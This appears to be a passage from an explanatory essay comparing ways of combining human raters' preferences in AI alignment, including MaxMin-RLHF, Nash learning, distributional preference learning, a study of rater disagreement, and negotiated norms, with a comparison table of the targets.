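*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single reward model with one for each group of raters. The algorithm finds the groups by repeatedly assigning each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, then refitting the models. It then repeatedly updates the policy to improve results for whichever group is currently worst served.

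In a test of this, GPT-4 played raters from two groups with different tastes. A single reward model predicted one group's preferences correctly 70 per cent of the time when the groups were the same size, but only 42 per cent when the other group was ten times larger. The policy trained on this lopsided data beat the original model in 55 per cent of comparisons judged by the majority's tastes and 45 per cent judged by the minority's. The max-min policy won 57.5 and 60 per cent respectively. GPT-4 also judged these comparisons, on only 50 prompts, so the test is weak evidence of how real groups would react.

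In the example with 90 local raters, suppose each group gives its preferred response a score of 1 and the other a score of 0. The max-min policy would then choose A and B half the time each, so both groups do equally well. That is fairer to the ten distant raters, but it is still a compromise between groups of raters. If the panel had no distant raters, the policy would always choose A. The method also protects a dissatisfied group even if its dissatisfaction comes from prejudice.

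Nash learning, another alternative, drops the single score and looks for a policy whose responses raters would prefer at least half the time to those of any rival policy. It works well when preferences form a cycle, where most raters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. But if one response beats every other by a majority, Nash learning without a divergence penalty always gives that response. It would choose A in the original example, as a majority vote would.

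Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. A wide range indicates that raters disagree or judged by different standards. The researchers tested the method on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. On prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25 per cent of the time. When the researchers ranked responses by the low end of their ranges, one version of the distributional model did so 13 per cent of the time, and it was almost as good as the ordinary model at recognising helpful answers.

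For the $5,000 question, a cautious ranking of this kind might favour an answer that sets out both options fairly, if neither group of raters strongly disliked it. But a developer can't tell from a wide range which group is biased, and a bias that all raters share produces no disagreement.

### An experiment with real raters

How developers handle disagreement among raters can matter more than which group the raters belong to. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Participants rated answers to gender-related questions on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. They disagreed with one another about the same answer in about 85 per cent of cases.

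Some of the disagreement was related to participants' gender and race. Men rated the answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44 per cent more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression on a five-point scale, so they are probably differences in odds rather than in average scores.

Ali and colleagues then trained seven open models on the toxicity ratings, using several methods to combine the ratings. The figures show how much each method reduced the models' toxicity scores.

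| Method | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating worked about 53 per cent better than a majority vote. It also gave the models more training data, but that can't fully explain the gain, because averaging did almost as well with one rating per answer. Unlike a majority vote, an average still reflects a minority's strong objection. Training on women's ratings instead of men's made a much smaller difference, reducing toxicity by a further 0.035.

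The experiment found lower toxicity, which isn't the same as impartiality, and nobody in it had to choose between people in need. GPT-4o mini scored the trained models' answers, though it agreed with human experts 85 per cent of the time. The result supports keeping raters' disagreements in the data, at least until developers know what caused them. In the example with 90 local raters, keeping all 100 votes would preserve the evidence that ten people objected, but the reward model would still score A higher.

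### Agreed norms in place of summed preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should stop treating combined preferences as the goal. When raters judge which of two answers is less harmful, they are applying a standard rather than reporting what would be good for themselves, and their verdicts are evidence of what that standard requires. Adding up users' preferences also doesn't always settle what a chatbot should do. Most users might enjoy one that generates copyrighted stories, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto.

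They also doubt that anyone could compute a sum like Harsanyi's for all of humanity. People have no agreed scale for comparing their gains, and no company or government that could build a powerful AI system has much incentive to make it serve everyone equally. Attempting such a sum could give a few people enormous power.

One proposal is for the people with a stake in an AI system to negotiate norms for its role. A good assistant would help its user within limits that protect everyone else. It might comfort Maya and help her write to Tom, but it wouldn't help her deceive him. For the $5,000 question, a norm might require the assistant to describe both options accurately and leave the choice to the user.

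People may fail to agree on norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that developers could use norms people would accept in a hypothetical negotiation, and that groups can run separate systems when these barely affect outsiders. They also expect people to agree on a few norms more easily than on a scale for comparing everyone's gains. This seems right for a rule against deceiving third parties, but it is less convincing when money is scarce, because a norm must then either set how much distant people count or let the user decide, which leaves the user's partiality in place.

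Negotiation also favours those with something to bargain with, as Hume's convention of justice did. The fifty children had nothing to offer Hume's property owners, and they have nothing to offer a chatbot company. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean towards a stricter test, under which developers should be able to justify a norm to every stakeholder on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. Stakeholders would include the children's families, and perhaps future people if someone spoke for them. But negotiation can't reveal what absent people would reasonably reject, so somebody has to imagine it, as Smith's spectator was meant to do.

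Someone who adds up benefits, counting every affected person equally, could still accept most of these norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, like Kawall, separate the rule for making decisions from the standard for judging them. A person who adds up benefits might support a norm of honest, limited assistance because a chatbot that follows it does more good than one that tries to calculate the total benefit of each reply.

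The table compares the possible targets for combined feedback.

| Target | Data needed | Bias removed | Bias left | Source of legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of raters | One vote per rater | Individual leanings that cancel out | Favouritism that most raters share | Majority rule, if the raters represent those affected |
| Equal weight for each group of raters | Votes and each rater's group | The larger group's advantage | Each group's favouritism, and neglect of groups with no raters | Equal standing of groups |
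| Worst-served group of raters | A reward model for each group | Neglect of minority raters | The groups' prejudices, and neglect of absent people | Protection of minorities |
| Hume's general point of view | Who deals with the user, and how the advice usually affects them | The rater's own ties and interests | Preference for the user's circle | A standpoint that everyone can share |
| Smith's impartial spectator | Everyone's circumstances, including promises and family ties | Self-interest and personal attachment | Prejudices the spectator learned from society | An informed judge with no stake |
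| Equal weight for each affected person | Everyone's gains and losses on one scale | Nearness, vividness, similarity and neglect of numbers | Bias in the estimates | Equal importance of persons |
| Priority to the worst-off affected person | How well off each response leaves everyone | Nearness, vividness, similarity and neglect of the worst off | Bias in the estimates | Special concern for those with least |
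| Agreed norms for the AI's role | Negotiation among stakeholders or their representatives | Favouritism that the norms forbid | Unequal bargaining power, and neglect of absent people | Fair agreement |
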